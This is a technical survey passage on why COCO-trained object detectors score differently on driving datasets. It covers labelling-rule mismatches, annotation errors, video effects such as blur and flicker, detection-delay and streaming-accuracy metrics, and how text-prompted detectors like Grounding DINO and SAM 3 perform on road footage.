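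Correct detections of the excluded people count as false positives if the tester deletes those people's labels. If the tester marks them as ignore regions instead, the scoring program discards the detections, so they don't affect the score.

Datasets use such regions for groups too. COCO has "crowd" regions, Cityscapes has group labels for people and bicycles, and KITTI has "don't care" regions that may contain any kind of road user. A tester can easily lose these when converting labels between file formats.

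When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled KITTI, they found 22,710 objects without an original label, in addition to the 39,597 labelled ones. About 71 percent of the unlabelled objects were inside "don't care" regions. A detector that found exactly these objects, labelled and unlabelled, would have a precision of 86 percent if the scoring program ignored detections inside those regions, but 64 percent if the tester had deleted the regions.

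Bicycles in Cityscapes raise the same issue. Relabelling the validation images increased the number of labelled bicycles from 1,175 to 1,872, partly because annotators labelled bicycles individually where the original had one group label. With the original labels, a COCO-trained detector that picks out each bicycle in a rack is penalised unless the scoring accounts for the group regions.

### Missing and mistaken labels

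Some disagreements are annotators' mistakes. Penquitt and colleagues had experts check samples of images for visible objects without labels. The original annotators had missed 13.1 percent of objects in COCO, 11.1 percent in Cityscapes and 41.5 percent in KITTI, counting KITTI's "don't care" regions. Wrong class names were much rarer, at 0.7 percent of the original labels in COCO, 0.1 percent in Cityscapes and 2.6 percent in KITTI.

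Most of the objects missing from the labels are small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that at least 80 percent of annotators agreed on, missing labels in KITTI fell from 57.4 percent of the original total to 2.4 percent. Label errors therefore affect scores for distant road users more than scores for nearby ones.

Evidence on BDD100K is more limited. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) reports at least 34 errors, mostly wrong class names. The count comes from checking only the labels a program had flagged, so it is a poor guide to the overall error rate.

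New labels changed the detectors' scores substantially. Grounding DINO was used here without training on either road dataset, while RT-DETR-L and YOLOv8-L had trained on the original labels of the dataset used for the test:

| Detector | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, new labels | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, unchanged | 34.2 | 43.8 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
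| RT-DETR-L, in-domain | 38.2 | 42.5 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L, in-domain | 38.1 | 44.4 | 74.7 | 26.7 |

On KITTI, Grounding DINO trails RT-DETR-L by 49.3 points with the original labels and leads it by 12.1 with the new ones. On Cityscapes, it trails YOLOv8-L by 3.9 points with the original labels and by 0.6 with the new ones. These differences show that an in-domain detector's advantage can come largely from having learned the dataset's labelling rules. They aren't strictly transfer losses, because Grounding DINO isn't a COCO-trained version of RT-DETR-L or YOLOv8-L.

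For large objects alone on KITTI, Grounding DINO's score rose from 36.2 to 67.5 with the new labels, while RT-DETR-L's fell from 80.2 to 44.4. Unlabelled distant objects therefore can't be the whole explanation, and different box rules and class definitions are more likely causes of the large-object changes. Penquitt and colleagues asked for tight boxes around each object, which would suit a detector trained on boxes around visible parts better than one trained on KITTI's full-extent boxes.

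Label errors can also affect which detector scores best. Rankings stayed mostly stable in Penquitt and colleagues' tests, but *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) reports significant changes in ranking after correcting COCO's outlines. That comparison scored outlines instead of boxes, so it was more sensitive to imprecisely drawn edges.

### The same photos under different rules

The KITTI result mixes several kinds of label change. Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, provide a cleaner measurement because they kept both the photos and the 80 class names the same. They had all 123,287 of COCO's training and validation photos relabelled, with tighter outlines and more of the crowds split into individuals. They then trained one Faster R-CNN on each set of labels:

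| Tested on | Trained on COCO's labels | Trained on the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| COCO's labels | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| New labels | 39.1 | 40.9 |

Training under the other set of rules lowered the score by 1.8 to 1.9 points. The photos are identical, so none of this loss comes from visual differences. The loss is probably larger for road datasets, whose rules differ more from COCO's than these did. The annotators here started from COCO's existing labels and could leave them unchanged.

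Zimmermann and colleagues also scored one set of labels as if it were a detector's output and got only 47.0 or 48.3 mAP, depending on which set they treated as the truth. Current detectors score above 60 on COCO, so they match its labels better than a second team of people did. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that detectors learn COCO's labelling habits, which would help only on COCO.

However, detectors can score above 48 because they can rank their doubtful boxes last, where mistakes lower the score only slightly. Human labels have no confidence scores, so a disputed object lowers precision as much as an obvious mistake.

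### What renaming recovers

Chakraborty and colleagues tried to separate the effect of naming from that of visual shift in their grid of training and test datasets. Their standard scoring discarded any class name that the two datasets didn't share, so they renamed predictions and scored the same boxes again. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how similar each predicted name was to each name in the test dataset. If the highest similarity was at least 0.6, where identical names score 1, they gave the prediction the most similar name.

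According to the labels on the grid, the COCO-trained detector's score rose from 20.6 to 23.5 on Cityscapes and from 13.1 to 16.0 on BDD100K. Each gain is 2.9 points, which is 15 percent of the transfer loss on Cityscapes and 17 percent on BDD100K. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that visual shift accounts for most of the remaining loss.

The renaming test doesn't show that the remaining gap comes from visual shift, because renaming classes doesn't change the boxes. It can't turn a visible-part box into a full-body one, restore a lost ignore region or add a missing label. Errors from these problems remain in the gap after renaming and can be mistaken for visual shift.

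Renaming doesn't fix the most important difference in names, which is that Cityscapes labels riders separately from other people. Because COCO's "person" has an exact match in Cityscapes, a detected rider keeps the name "person" and never matches the "rider" label. The other six shared names also match exactly, so on Cityscapes the gain from renaming can come only from boxes with one of COCO's other 73 names, and the paper doesn't show which ones.

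Some of the gain may also come from accepting poor matches. Chakraborty and colleagues give the transfer from Cityscapes to COCO as an example of genuine confusion between classes, and the wrong and right names there had an average similarity of 0.58, barely below the cut-off. On the other hand, renaming happens after NMS, which can lower the gain. If a detector puts two differently named boxes on one van and both become "car", the second counts as a false positive.

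The paper also reports conflicting scores for the Objects365-trained detector on BDD100K, which renaming raises to 13.2 in the main results but to 58.0 in a later table. The 13.2 is much more believable, because 58.0 is almost twice what the BDD100K-trained detector scored.

Still, visual shift is probably the larger cause on Cityscapes. Its boxes cover only the visible part of each object, as COCO's do, and the standard scoring already leaves out riders. Renaming, relabelling and the test on identical photos each point to an effect of roughly 2 to 5 points from class names and labelling rules, compared with a transfer loss of 19.6 points. No comparable estimate exists for BDD100K because nobody has published a full relabelling of it.

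### Separating label mismatch from missed objects

A tester can find out how much of a low score comes from labels by matching the same predictions several times, under looser and looser rules. A few hundred frames are enough for a first estimate:

1. Look at about 50 labelled examples of each road class with the detector's boxes drawn on top, and base the mapping table on those. A language model can write a first draft. The developers of *DynAlign* (2025) used GPT-4 for this, then corrected its table by hand because the datasets defined their classes differently.
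2. Turn group labels, "don't care" regions and classes without an equivalent into ignore regions. Then count the labelled road users that the detector finds with the right name and an IoU of at least 0.50.
3. Match the remaining labels to unused boxes with any road-user name. These objects have a naming problem.
4. Lower the IoU threshold to 0.1, the limit below which Penquitt and colleagues call an object missing rather than misaligned. Check the new matches by eye. If a box fits the visible part of a half-hidden person, the rules differ, but if it cuts through a person in full view, the detector drew it badly.
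5. Count the labels that still have no match as missed objects.
6. Review the false positives, starting with the most confident, for real objects that nobody labelled. With Grounding DINO's predictions, Penquitt and colleagues found that this simple ranking beat three specialized methods. At its best cut-off on KITTI, 57 percent of the flagged boxes were real label errors, compared with 28 percent on Cityscapes.

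Suppose a test has 1,000 labelled people. The detector matches 520 of them in step 2, another 60 in step 3 and 140 in step 4, and misses the other 280. Its recall is 52 percent by the strict count, but it responded in some way to 72 percent of the people. A better mapping table would recover the 60, and relabelling might recover many of the 140. Only a change to the detector, its confidence threshold or its input would help with the 280.

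## What does live video reveal that still images do not?

A detector that scores well on single frames can still detect a pedestrian too late for the vehicle to react. In one experiment, deleting the first five detections of every object lowered mAP by only one point but raised the average delay from 9.0 frames to 13.8. Computing time can also lower a detector's score on live video. One accurate COCO-trained detector scored 38.0 on road clips when it had unlimited time for each frame, but 6.2 when the clips kept running while it processed each frame.

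Video frames also look different from photos because of motion blur, compression and the way the camera's shutter works. These differences seem to reduce accuracy less than late detections do, although few studies have measured them on road footage.

### Four differences between video and photos

*Analysing domain shift factors between videos and images for object detection* (Kalogeiton, Ferrari and Schmid, 2015) compares an R-CNN detector trained on PASCAL VOC photos with one trained on frames from YouTube clips. Both training sets had the same number of labelled objects, from ten classes such as cars, horses and trains. R-CNN is a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest.

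They then removed four differences between the training sets, one after another:

- **Box accuracy.** Programs that find moving objects automatically had drawn the boxes on the video frames, and the better program got only 54 percent of them roughly right. The researchers replaced these with boxes drawn by people.
- **Variety.** Neighbouring frames often show the same object in the same pose. Only about half of the video examples were distinct, compared with 97 percent of those in photos, so they kept one example from each group of near-duplicates.
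- **Image quality.** Edges were weaker in the video frames because of blur, compression and low contrast. They blurred the photos to match.
- **Poses and viewpoints.** Horses jumped hurdles in the photos but not in the videos, for example. They kept only examples with a close counterpart in the other set.

The table shows how far each detector led on its own kind of image, in mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50:

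| Differences removed so far | Photo-trained detector's lead on photos | Video-trained detector's lead on video |
|---|---|---|
| Box accuracy | 18.5 | 3.6 |
| Box accuracy and variety | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| The above and motion blur | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| All four | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for anyone running a photo-trained detector on video. With accurate boxes in both training sets, the photo-trained detector trailed the video-trained one by only 3.6 points. Blurring the training photos didn't help. Matching the poses and viewpoints across the two training sets nearly closed the gap, but mostly because the video-trained detector got worse after losing examples that resembled the test clips.

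People had framed the YouTube clips much as they frame photos, and objects took up almost the same share of the image in both sets. The comparison therefore mostly leaves out the effects of distance and viewpoint. Its 3.6-point gap is much smaller than the 15.0 points that Zhou and colleagues' COCO-trained detector lost on Cityscapes at the same IoU threshold. This suggests that video itself isn't the main problem, though a camera on a moving vehicle may produce more blur than most YouTube clips.

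### Blur, shutter and compression

Motion blur depends on how far an object moves across the image while the shutter is open. The example camera from earlier sections has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, and the car carrying it travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). On a straight road, a pedestrian standing 3 metres to one side of the camera's path blurs across about 9 pixels at a distance of 10 metres, 2 pixels at 20 metres and 0.4 pixels at 50 metres.

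Turning blurs distant people more than driving straight does. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second, everything in the image smears by about 7 pixels, more than half the width of an adult at 50 metres. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) notes that detection failures increase as blur gets more severe. Testers can also measure this effect by artificially blurring sharp images. A test that uses only clips of straight driving in daylight, when exposures are short, would miss most of it.

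Most cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row from top to bottom. If the camera turns during the recording, upright objects appear to lean. In *Let's Roll*, Hu, Datta and colleagues (2023) used a game engine to compare rolling shutters with global shutters, which record all rows at once. They fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv8 on each kind of image. At an IoU threshold of 0.50, it scored 82 with either shutter. Its average score over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 was 60 with the global shutter and 44 with the rolling one.

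The labels may explain more of that 16-point drop than the shutter does. People drew the boxes on the rolling-shutter images, and these were on average 29 percent smaller than the boxes the game engine drew on the global-shutter images. In a test where the pedestrians moved ten times as fast, which should have made the distortion worse, the boxes differed in size by only 4 percent and the drop was 13 points.

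A simple calculation also suggests that the effect on distant people is small. If the camera takes 33 milliseconds to read 720 rows, it reads the 34 rows that show an adult at 50 metres in 1.6 milliseconds. Even in the 20-degree turn, that person would appear to lean by only about half a pixel.

Moderate compression seems to lower mAP only slightly. Sakthi, Kerofsky and colleagues (*Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks*, 2024) trained YOLOv7 on uncompressed fisheye images and tested it on compressed ones. They compressed the images with two common video formats, AVC and HEVC, whose settings run from 0 (almost no loss) to 51 (extreme compression). At a setting of 30, mAP fell by about 1 percent with AVC and by more than 2 percent with the standard form of HEVC, which made the files over 50 times smaller.

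However, one of their test sets consists of automotive frames taken more than a second apart and the other comes from fixed traffic cameras, so neither is continuous footage from a moving vehicle.

### Detections that come and go

Small differences between frames can change what a detector finds even if its average score barely changes. Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, ran COCO-trained detectors on street video in which almost nothing moved. The number of cars and people that YOLOv5 correctly detected still changed by as much as 42 percent of the labelled total between neighbouring frames.

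To look for causes, they pointed a camera at motionless models of people and cars and removed one disturbance at a time:

| Video of the motionless models | Largest change between two neighbouring frames | Largest range within ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed, under a fluorescent lamp | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Uncompressed, under a fluorescent lamp | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| Uncompressed, under a flicker-free lamp | 8.7% | 13.0% |

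These figures describe the worst moments in each recording, and most of the percentages match a whole number of objects in a scene of 23. A change of 17.4 percent would be four objects, and 8.7 percent would be two. Each step therefore improves the worst pair of frames by about one object. Paul and colleagues also found statistically significant differences over 200 frames, but neighbouring frames aren't independent, so their tests probably overstate how certain those differences are.

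Some of the remaining fluctuation seems to come from the camera's automatic exposure. When the researchers lowered the maximum exposure from 1/4 to 1/120 of a second, the largest change between neighbouring frames fell from 13.0 to 8.7 percent. A camera on a vehicle must adjust its exposure much more often, for example when it passes under a bridge or meets oncoming headlights.

*Albireo* (2026), which describes a video detection system for small computers, calls a brief miss of a still-visible object "detector flicker". Flicker disrupts trackers, the programs that link detections of the same object from frame to frame. In a street clip with 29 real tracks, Paul and colleagues' tracker produced 157, because it started a new track each time the detector found a lost object again. Retraining the last part of YOLOv5 on 34,000 video frames reduced the number to 94.

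A tracker can cover a short gap by keeping an object's box for a few frames after the detector loses it. *Albireo* allows two missed detections in a row. Allowing five or eight lowered its accuracy in early tests because outdated boxes stayed in the output.

### The same recall, one second apart

Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 10 seconds at 30 frames per second, or 300 frames. Detector A misses the pedestrian in every tenth frame, while Detector B misses the pedestrian only in the first 30 frames. Both have a recall of 90 percent, and if they also have the same confidences and false positives, they have the same AP.

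A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s covers 15 metres before detector B reports the pedestrian. A tracker that bridges single missed frames can repair detector A's output but not detector B's, because detector B provides no earlier box to carry forward.

One way to measure consistency over time is to score the worst frame in each short stretch of video. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues (2021) picked one frame at random from each clip and took up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Reviewers discarded neighbours that looked noticeably different. The researchers scored classifiers, which only name what an image shows, by the share of these groups with every frame classified correctly. For detectors, they replaced each chosen frame with the neighbour that had the lowest AP and calculated mAP on those frames.

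Scores for two versions of Faster R-CNN fell from 62.8 to 48.8 and from 63.1 to 50.6. The score for R-FCN, a related detector, fell from 79.4 to 63.7. When the researchers scored only the boxes, not the class names, the drops were still 10.6 to 12.4 points. The detectors were therefore misplacing or missing boxes as well as confusing classes.

These drops don't predict the loss for a COCO-trained detector on the road, because the detectors had trained on ImageNet video, which shows many animals as well as vehicles. Choosing the worst of about 20 frames is also a severe test. If a detector had 90 percent recall and its misses were independent from frame to frame, it would detect an object in every frame of only 11 percent of 21-frame stretches.

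In the pedestrian example, the share of frames with no miss within ten frames either way is 0 percent for detector A and 87 percent for detector B. This kind of score reveals flicker, but detector B gets a much higher score despite being a full second late.

### Measuring detection delay

Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, designed a measure for the problem with detector B. They count the frames between an object's first appearance and its first detection, capped at 30, and average the counts over all objects. A detector could achieve zero delay by reporting boxes everywhere, so they first set each detector's confidence threshold to allow a fixed number of false positives per labelled object.

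They repeat the count at six levels, from 0.1 to 3.2 false positives per labelled object, and combine the results as follows:

p = 1 / (mean delay + 1)

Average delay = 1 / (mean of the six values of p) − 1

If a detector had the same chance of finding an object in every frame, p would be that chance. Averaging p instead of the delays gives more weight to differences between short delays. Increasing the delay from zero frames to one lowers p from 1 to 0.5, while increasing it from 14 frames to 15 barely changes p.

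Mao, Yang and Dally tested the measure on 120 ImageNet clips containing 666 objects. They altered the output of R-FCN in two ways:

| Output of R-FCN | mAP | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64 | 9.0 frames |
| First five detections of each object deleted | 63 | 13.8 frames |
| Higher confidence for detections 20 or more frames after an object appears | 70 | 8.9 frames |

At 30 frames per second, the extra 4.8 frames last 0.16 seconds, in which a car moving at 15 m/s travels 2.4 metres. Few of an object's detections come from its first moments in view, so deleting those early detections hardly affects mAP. Boosting the later detections raises mAP by six points but gives a driver almost no extra warning.

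Methods designed to improve video detection can increase detection delay. FGFA, which combines information from several frames, raised mAP from 64.2 to 67.5 but also increased the delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames. In one example, its confidence score rose gradually after the object appeared.

The 30-frame limit hides very long delays. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, R-FCN took more than 100 frames to find each of about 10 percent of the objects, but the measure would count each delay as 30 frames. The measured delay also depends on when annotators start labelling an object. If they start when a pedestrian is 15 pixels tall, most of the delay may be the time it takes for the person to get closer. Reporting separately on people who step out from behind something nearby would make a road test more informative.

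### How streaming accuracy counts computing time

Detection delay, as defined above, ignores the time a detector takes to process each frame. During a delay of 100 milliseconds, a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres. *Towards Streaming Perception* introduced streaming accuracy to include that time in the score. The procedure is:

1. Send frames to the detector at the rate the camera recorded them, 30 per second.
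2. When the detector finishes a frame, store its boxes in place of the previous ones and start on the newest frame available.
3. Each time a new frame arrives, compare the latest stored boxes with that frame's labels.
4. Calculate mAP from these comparisons in the usual way.

HTC, the detector in the opening example, took 700 milliseconds per frame. Its boxes were therefore 0.7 seconds old when they became available and 1.4 seconds old when the next set replaced them. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 10.5 to 21 metres in that time.

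The researchers ran COCO-trained detectors unchanged on Argoverse-HD, using one graphics processor from 2017. The main results were:

| Detector and method | Time per frame | Streaming mAP |
|---|---|---|
| HTC, full-size frames | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet, one-fifth width | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, half width | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, with better timing | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, also predicting movement | 57 ms | 16.7 |
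| The same, at three-quarter width | 93 ms | 17.8 |

RetinaNet could keep up with the camera only by shrinking the frames so much that it missed most small objects. Mask R-CNN did better, even though it had to skip frames. When the researchers simulated an unlimited number of processors, the best score rose only to 20.3, because more processors let a system start on every frame but don't shorten the time each frame takes.

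Leaving the processor idle until the next frame arrives sometimes makes the detector's output more current. Suppose frames arrive at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the detector takes 1.7 frame intervals to process each one. It finishes frame 0 at time 1.7. If it starts on frame 1 immediately, it finishes at 3.4, and the latest boxes available when frame 4 arrives are three frames old. If it waits for frame 2, it finishes at 3.7, and the latest boxes are only two frames old when frame 4 arrives.

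The researchers predicted movement by linking each object's boxes over time, estimating its speed across the image and moving its box forward. This took less than 2 milliseconds, but the method can't recover an object the detector hasn't found.

Streaming accuracy can exaggerate the danger when the vehicle turns. At 20 degrees per second, the image shifts about 35 pixels in 100 milliseconds, so the old box around an adult at 50 metres, who is 12 pixels wide, no longer overlaps the person. However, a vehicle can measure its own rotation and correct for it. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that two-dimensional streaming methods without this information must estimate the camera's movement as well as that of other road users.

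### Faster detectors and newer results

Current detectors can process a frame in a few milliseconds, well within the 33 milliseconds between frames. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) explains that this speed simplifies the task, because the latest output is always one frame old and a detector can learn to predict the next frame.

*CorrDiff* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists streaming scores for detectors fine-tuned on Argoverse-HD. YOLOX-L scored 32.5 without predicting ahead. StreamYOLO-L, which predicts ahead, scored 36.1, and the paper's own method scored 38.1. That method scored 65.7 on large objects but only 16.6 on small ones, so distant road users remain a weakness.

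These scores are about twice the best from 2020, but the newer models trained on driving footage and ran on faster hardware, so the scores don't show that unchanged COCO-trained detectors have improved as much. *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (2026) tests a COCO-trained detector on Argoverse-HD without fine-tuning, but it scores the detector frame by frame because streaming accuracy would depend on the hardware.

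That dependence makes published streaming scores hard to apply to another vehicle. Zhang and colleagues found that one detector took anywhere from 27 to 58 milliseconds on the same machine, depending on what else was running. When they doubled all the delays, a small version of their method scored between 23.3 and 26.1 on four machines. With delays 16 times as long, it scored between 9.4 and 12.0. Another table in the paper gives 30.3 for doubled delays, so the exact loss is uncertain.

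A single frame of delay can lower a detector's score even if the detector makes no mistakes. In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) compared perfect boxes with the true positions 33.3 milliseconds later and got an mAP of only 73.0. They used driving data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete frames, but this score depends only on how the labelled boxes move. They also trained a detector to predict 33.3 milliseconds ahead, which recovered 71 percent of the accuracy that event-based detection lost to the delay.

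Their timings also show why an average isn't enough. One existing event detector averaged 29.9 milliseconds, less than the 33.3 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second, but a tenth of its runs took longer than 37.3 milliseconds. These times include preparing the input and removing duplicate boxes. Advertised speeds may leave out such steps, which can take substantial time. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, moving image preparation to the graphics processor saved 21 milliseconds per frame.

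General-purpose AI models that interpret images are far slower. In *DrivingBench* (2026), several of them drove a real Toyota Corolla. The fastest, Astra, typically issued a new driving command 4.9 seconds after its previous request. The car had usually moved about 4 metres since the last image Astra had seen.

### From detection to warning

Delays from detection, tracking and computation add up. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in the first nine frames, the tracker needs three detections in a row before it reports a pedestrian, and computation adds 50 milliseconds. At 30 frames per second, the report comes about 0.42 seconds after the pedestrian appears. In that time, a car moving at 15 m/s travels more than 6 metres.

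Sapundzhi (2026) tested a complete warning system on 113 traffic events from dashcam videos and a driving simulator. The system used two specially trained YOLO12 models with validation scores of 93.5 and 94.8 mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50. It detected 68 events (60 percent) at least 1.5 seconds before the point of conflict.

At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 22.5 metres in 1.5 seconds. Stopping at 7 m/s², hard braking on a dry road, takes about 16 metres. The remaining 6 metres or so leave about 0.4 seconds for the system to confirm the hazard and apply the brakes, which is about the same as the delay in the example above.

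The 93 percent validation mAP measures the accuracy of boxes on labelled images. The 60 percent from the event test also depended on the rules for judging a collision risk, and some hazards may not have been visible 1.5 seconds ahead. The 60 percent is therefore not the detectors' recall, and the gap between the two figures doesn't measure transfer loss. The system gave timely warnings in 47 of 50 events involving traffic ahead of or behind the vehicle, so a detection less than 1.5 seconds ahead wasn't always too late.

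A larger automated test shows that event scores can be misleading. On 2,844 sequences from a dashcam collection, the system had a recall of 90.7 percent and an accuracy of 57.5 percent. These and the other reported scores imply that about half of the sequences counted as collisions, so a system that always raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of about 50 percent. But Sapundzhi notes that most of the clips were near misses, in which a warning may be correct even though no crash follows.

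Sapundzhi also cautions that the results don't establish that the system runs in real time on the small computer it was designed for. A test on that computer could record when each hazard first became visible, when the detector first drew a box around it and when the warning sounded. The gaps between those times would show whether a late warning came from the detector or from the software that used its boxes.

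## Does a higher COCO score mean better detection on the road?

COCO scores can distinguish good detectors from poor ones, but they are a weak guide for choosing among good ones. Across 25 detectors, the ranking on COCO is nearly the same as the ranking on a set of very different images, but among the best eight, the two rankings are unrelated. In one test on road video, two detectors that were less than a point apart on COCO scored 18 points apart.

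### Effective robustness

Detectors with higher COCO scores usually score higher on other images too, so a good result on unusual images may only show that a detector is good in general. Effective robustness is meant to correct for this. Researchers plot the COCO scores of ordinary detectors against their scores on the unusual images and fit a straight line. A new detector's effective robustness is how far its actual score on the unusual images lies above the score the line predicts.

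Mao and colleagues fitted their line in 2023 to 11 standard detectors, using COCO-O, the 6,782 web images described earlier. Its slope was 0.45:

Effective robustness = COCO-O score − 0.45 × COCO score

For Faster R-CNN, the scores given earlier work out as follows:

16.4 − (0.45 × 37.4) = −0.4

It lost 21 points, which is almost exactly what the line predicts from its COCO score. YOLOX-X scored 51.1 on COCO and 30.3 on COCO-O, 7.3 points above the line. GLIP-L, trained on images paired with text, had nearly the same COCO score (51.4) but scored 48.0 on COCO-O, 24.9 points above the line.

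Across the 25 detectors that Mao and colleagues list, COCO and COCO-O scores have a rank correlation of about 0.93, where 1 means the same order on both tests and 0 means no relation. But these detectors range widely on COCO, from SSD at 29.5 to a version of Mask R-CNN at 51.6. Among the eight that score above 45, the correlation is zero, and the Mask R-CNN with the highest COCO score comes last on COCO-O.

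### Only the weather images resemble roads

Only one of COCO-O's six groups of images shows real scenes in bad weather, and it has 961 images, or 14 percent of the total. The other five are artworks and crafts, which matter little for driving. Faster R-CNN lost 12.3 points on the weather images, compared with 21 on the full set.

The weather images also change the order of detectors:

| Detector | Backbone | COCO | COCO-O weather images |
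|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 25.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 30.3 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T | 42.5 | 34.2 |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | 44.5 | 30.2 |
| RetinaNet | PVTv2-B2 | 44.6 | 38.9 |

The last two detectors in the table differ by 0.1 points on COCO but by 8.7 in bad weather. Deformable DETR also loses its whole 5.1-point lead over the Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101. Mao and colleagues conclude that the backbone, which turns the image into features, affects robustness more than the parts that use those features to draw boxes. A developer comparing two detectors with similar COCO scores should therefore check which backbone each one uses.

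Even these images are only a rough substitute for road footage, because they cover all 80 COCO classes and photographers chose what to put in the frame.

### Rankings on road footage

Mao and colleagues ran a large set of unchanged COCO-trained detectors on COCO-O, but nobody seems to have done the same on BDD100K, Cityscapes or nuImages. Most available comparisons involve two or three detectors.

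A detector that is clearly better on COCO usually does better on road footage too. Mao and colleagues give COCO scores of 37.4 for Faster R-CNN and 33.7 for YOLOv3, and in Xue and Kim's KITTI test, Faster R-CNN beat YOLOv3 in every size and occlusion group except fully hidden vehicles. On the Argoverse-HD clips, the slower and more accurate HTC beat Mask R-CNN by 7.4 points. After fine-tuning on BDD100K, the three newer detectors Bernotas tested scored at least 9 points higher than the two older ones.

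Smaller leads are less reliable, as D-FINE's shrinking lead over RT-DETR suggested earlier. Robinson and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned even their training recipes to COCO. For example, some recipes add upside-down copies of the training photos. Robinson and colleagues left these out of RF-DETR's training because such copies could teach a vehicle's detector to report pedestrians reflected in puddles.

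RF-DETR's results don't show how well the COCO-trained model would work on the road without further training, because the model was retrained on each dataset in its main test beyond COCO.

### How a text prompt replaces a class list

RF-DETR and most of the detectors discussed so far have a fixed list of classes. As *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) explains, adding a class to such a detector means training it again. Text-prompted detectors avoid this by learning from images paired with words. Grounding DINO works roughly as follows:

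1. An image encoder turns the picture into features.
2. A language encoder turns the prompt, such as "auto-rickshaw", into features that the network can compare with those of the picture.
3. A decoder combines the two, proposes boxes and scores each one by how well it matches the words.

The user can change the prompt without changing the weights, but the detector will find auto-rickshaws only if it learned during training to match that word, or something close to it, to images. Grounding DINO was trained on about 1.8 million images. A later version, Grounding DINO 1.5, was trained on more than 20 million image-text pairs and scored 54.3 on COCO.

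*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system that takes one short noun phrase at a time and returns the outline and box of every matching object. The system estimates the probability that the named object is anywhere in the image, separately scores how well each box matches the phrase, and multiplies the two. Suppose it gives a dark shape a score of 0.9 for "bicycle" but estimates a probability of only 0.5 that the image contains any bicycle. The box's final confidence is then 0.45, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 discards it.

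SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a data-centre processor. On video, it stays close to real time with about five objects in view, far fewer than a busy street has.

Developers rarely test pretrained detectors on driving footage. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports that its larger model scores 50.0 on COCO without training on it, compared with 46.7 for GLIP-T. *LLMDet* (2025) reports results on COCO-O; LVIS, which has 1,203 everyday classes; a collection of 35 varied datasets; and several tests that use descriptive phrases. None of these benchmarks is mainly about roads.

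### Text-prompted detectors in bad weather

*Beyond Boundaries* offers one of the few road tests. It ran Grounding DINO unchanged on ACDC, a bad-weather driving dataset, and compared it with a detector that has the same backbone. That detector was trained on labelled Cityscapes images, then adapted to the new conditions without labels, partly by learning from Grounding DINO's predictions.

The table also gives the means without the "rider" class, recalculated from the per-class scores. The scores probably use an IoU threshold of 0.50, as is usual in adaptation research.

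| Condition | Grounding DINO, all classes | Adapted detector, all classes | Grounding DINO, without riders | Adapted detector, without riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 51.1 | 52.1 | 58.4 | 52.3 |
| Rain | 37.3 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Night | 27.9 | 30.2 | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Fog | 56.2 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 65.0 |

Grounding DINO comes within 7 points of the adapted detector in every condition. Much of the remaining gap comes from riders, on which it scores between 0 and 18.8. In one example from the paper, Grounding DINO labels a figure "person" that another detector labels "rider". A text prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will apply the label "rider" according to the dataset's rules.

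Excluding the rider class, Grounding DINO leads by 6 points in snow and trails by about 1 point in rain and at night. That is a strong result for a detector that wasn't trained specifically for driving, but some classes have very few examples, and the night images contain no buses. Darkness remains a serious problem. At night, Grounding DINO scored 61.5 on cars, 42.3 on people and 10.3 on bicycles.

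### Text-prompted detectors on BDD100K

Carion and colleagues tested several detectors on BDD100K images with a wide range of noun phrases. These images are part of a larger test collection. In 94 percent of that collection's image-phrase pairs, the phrase names something that isn't in the picture, so a detector must also correctly return nothing when the object is absent.

The finding score combines precision and recall for predictions with a confidence above 0.5, and covers only phrases that match something in the image. The combined score multiplies the finding score by a correlation that measures how well the detector judges whether the object is present at all. SAM 3 has a finding score of 60.1 and a correlation of 0.78, so its combined score is about 47. Both scores are calculated from outlines instead of boxes.

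| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | BDD100K, finding | BDD100K, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-D | 58.3 | not given | 20.9 | 6.7 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| LLMDet-L | 55.6 | 49.8 | 17.1 | 1.5 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 46.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 15.0 |
| Grounding DINO, smallest version | 45.7 | 35.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 42.4 | 24.7 | 7.6 |

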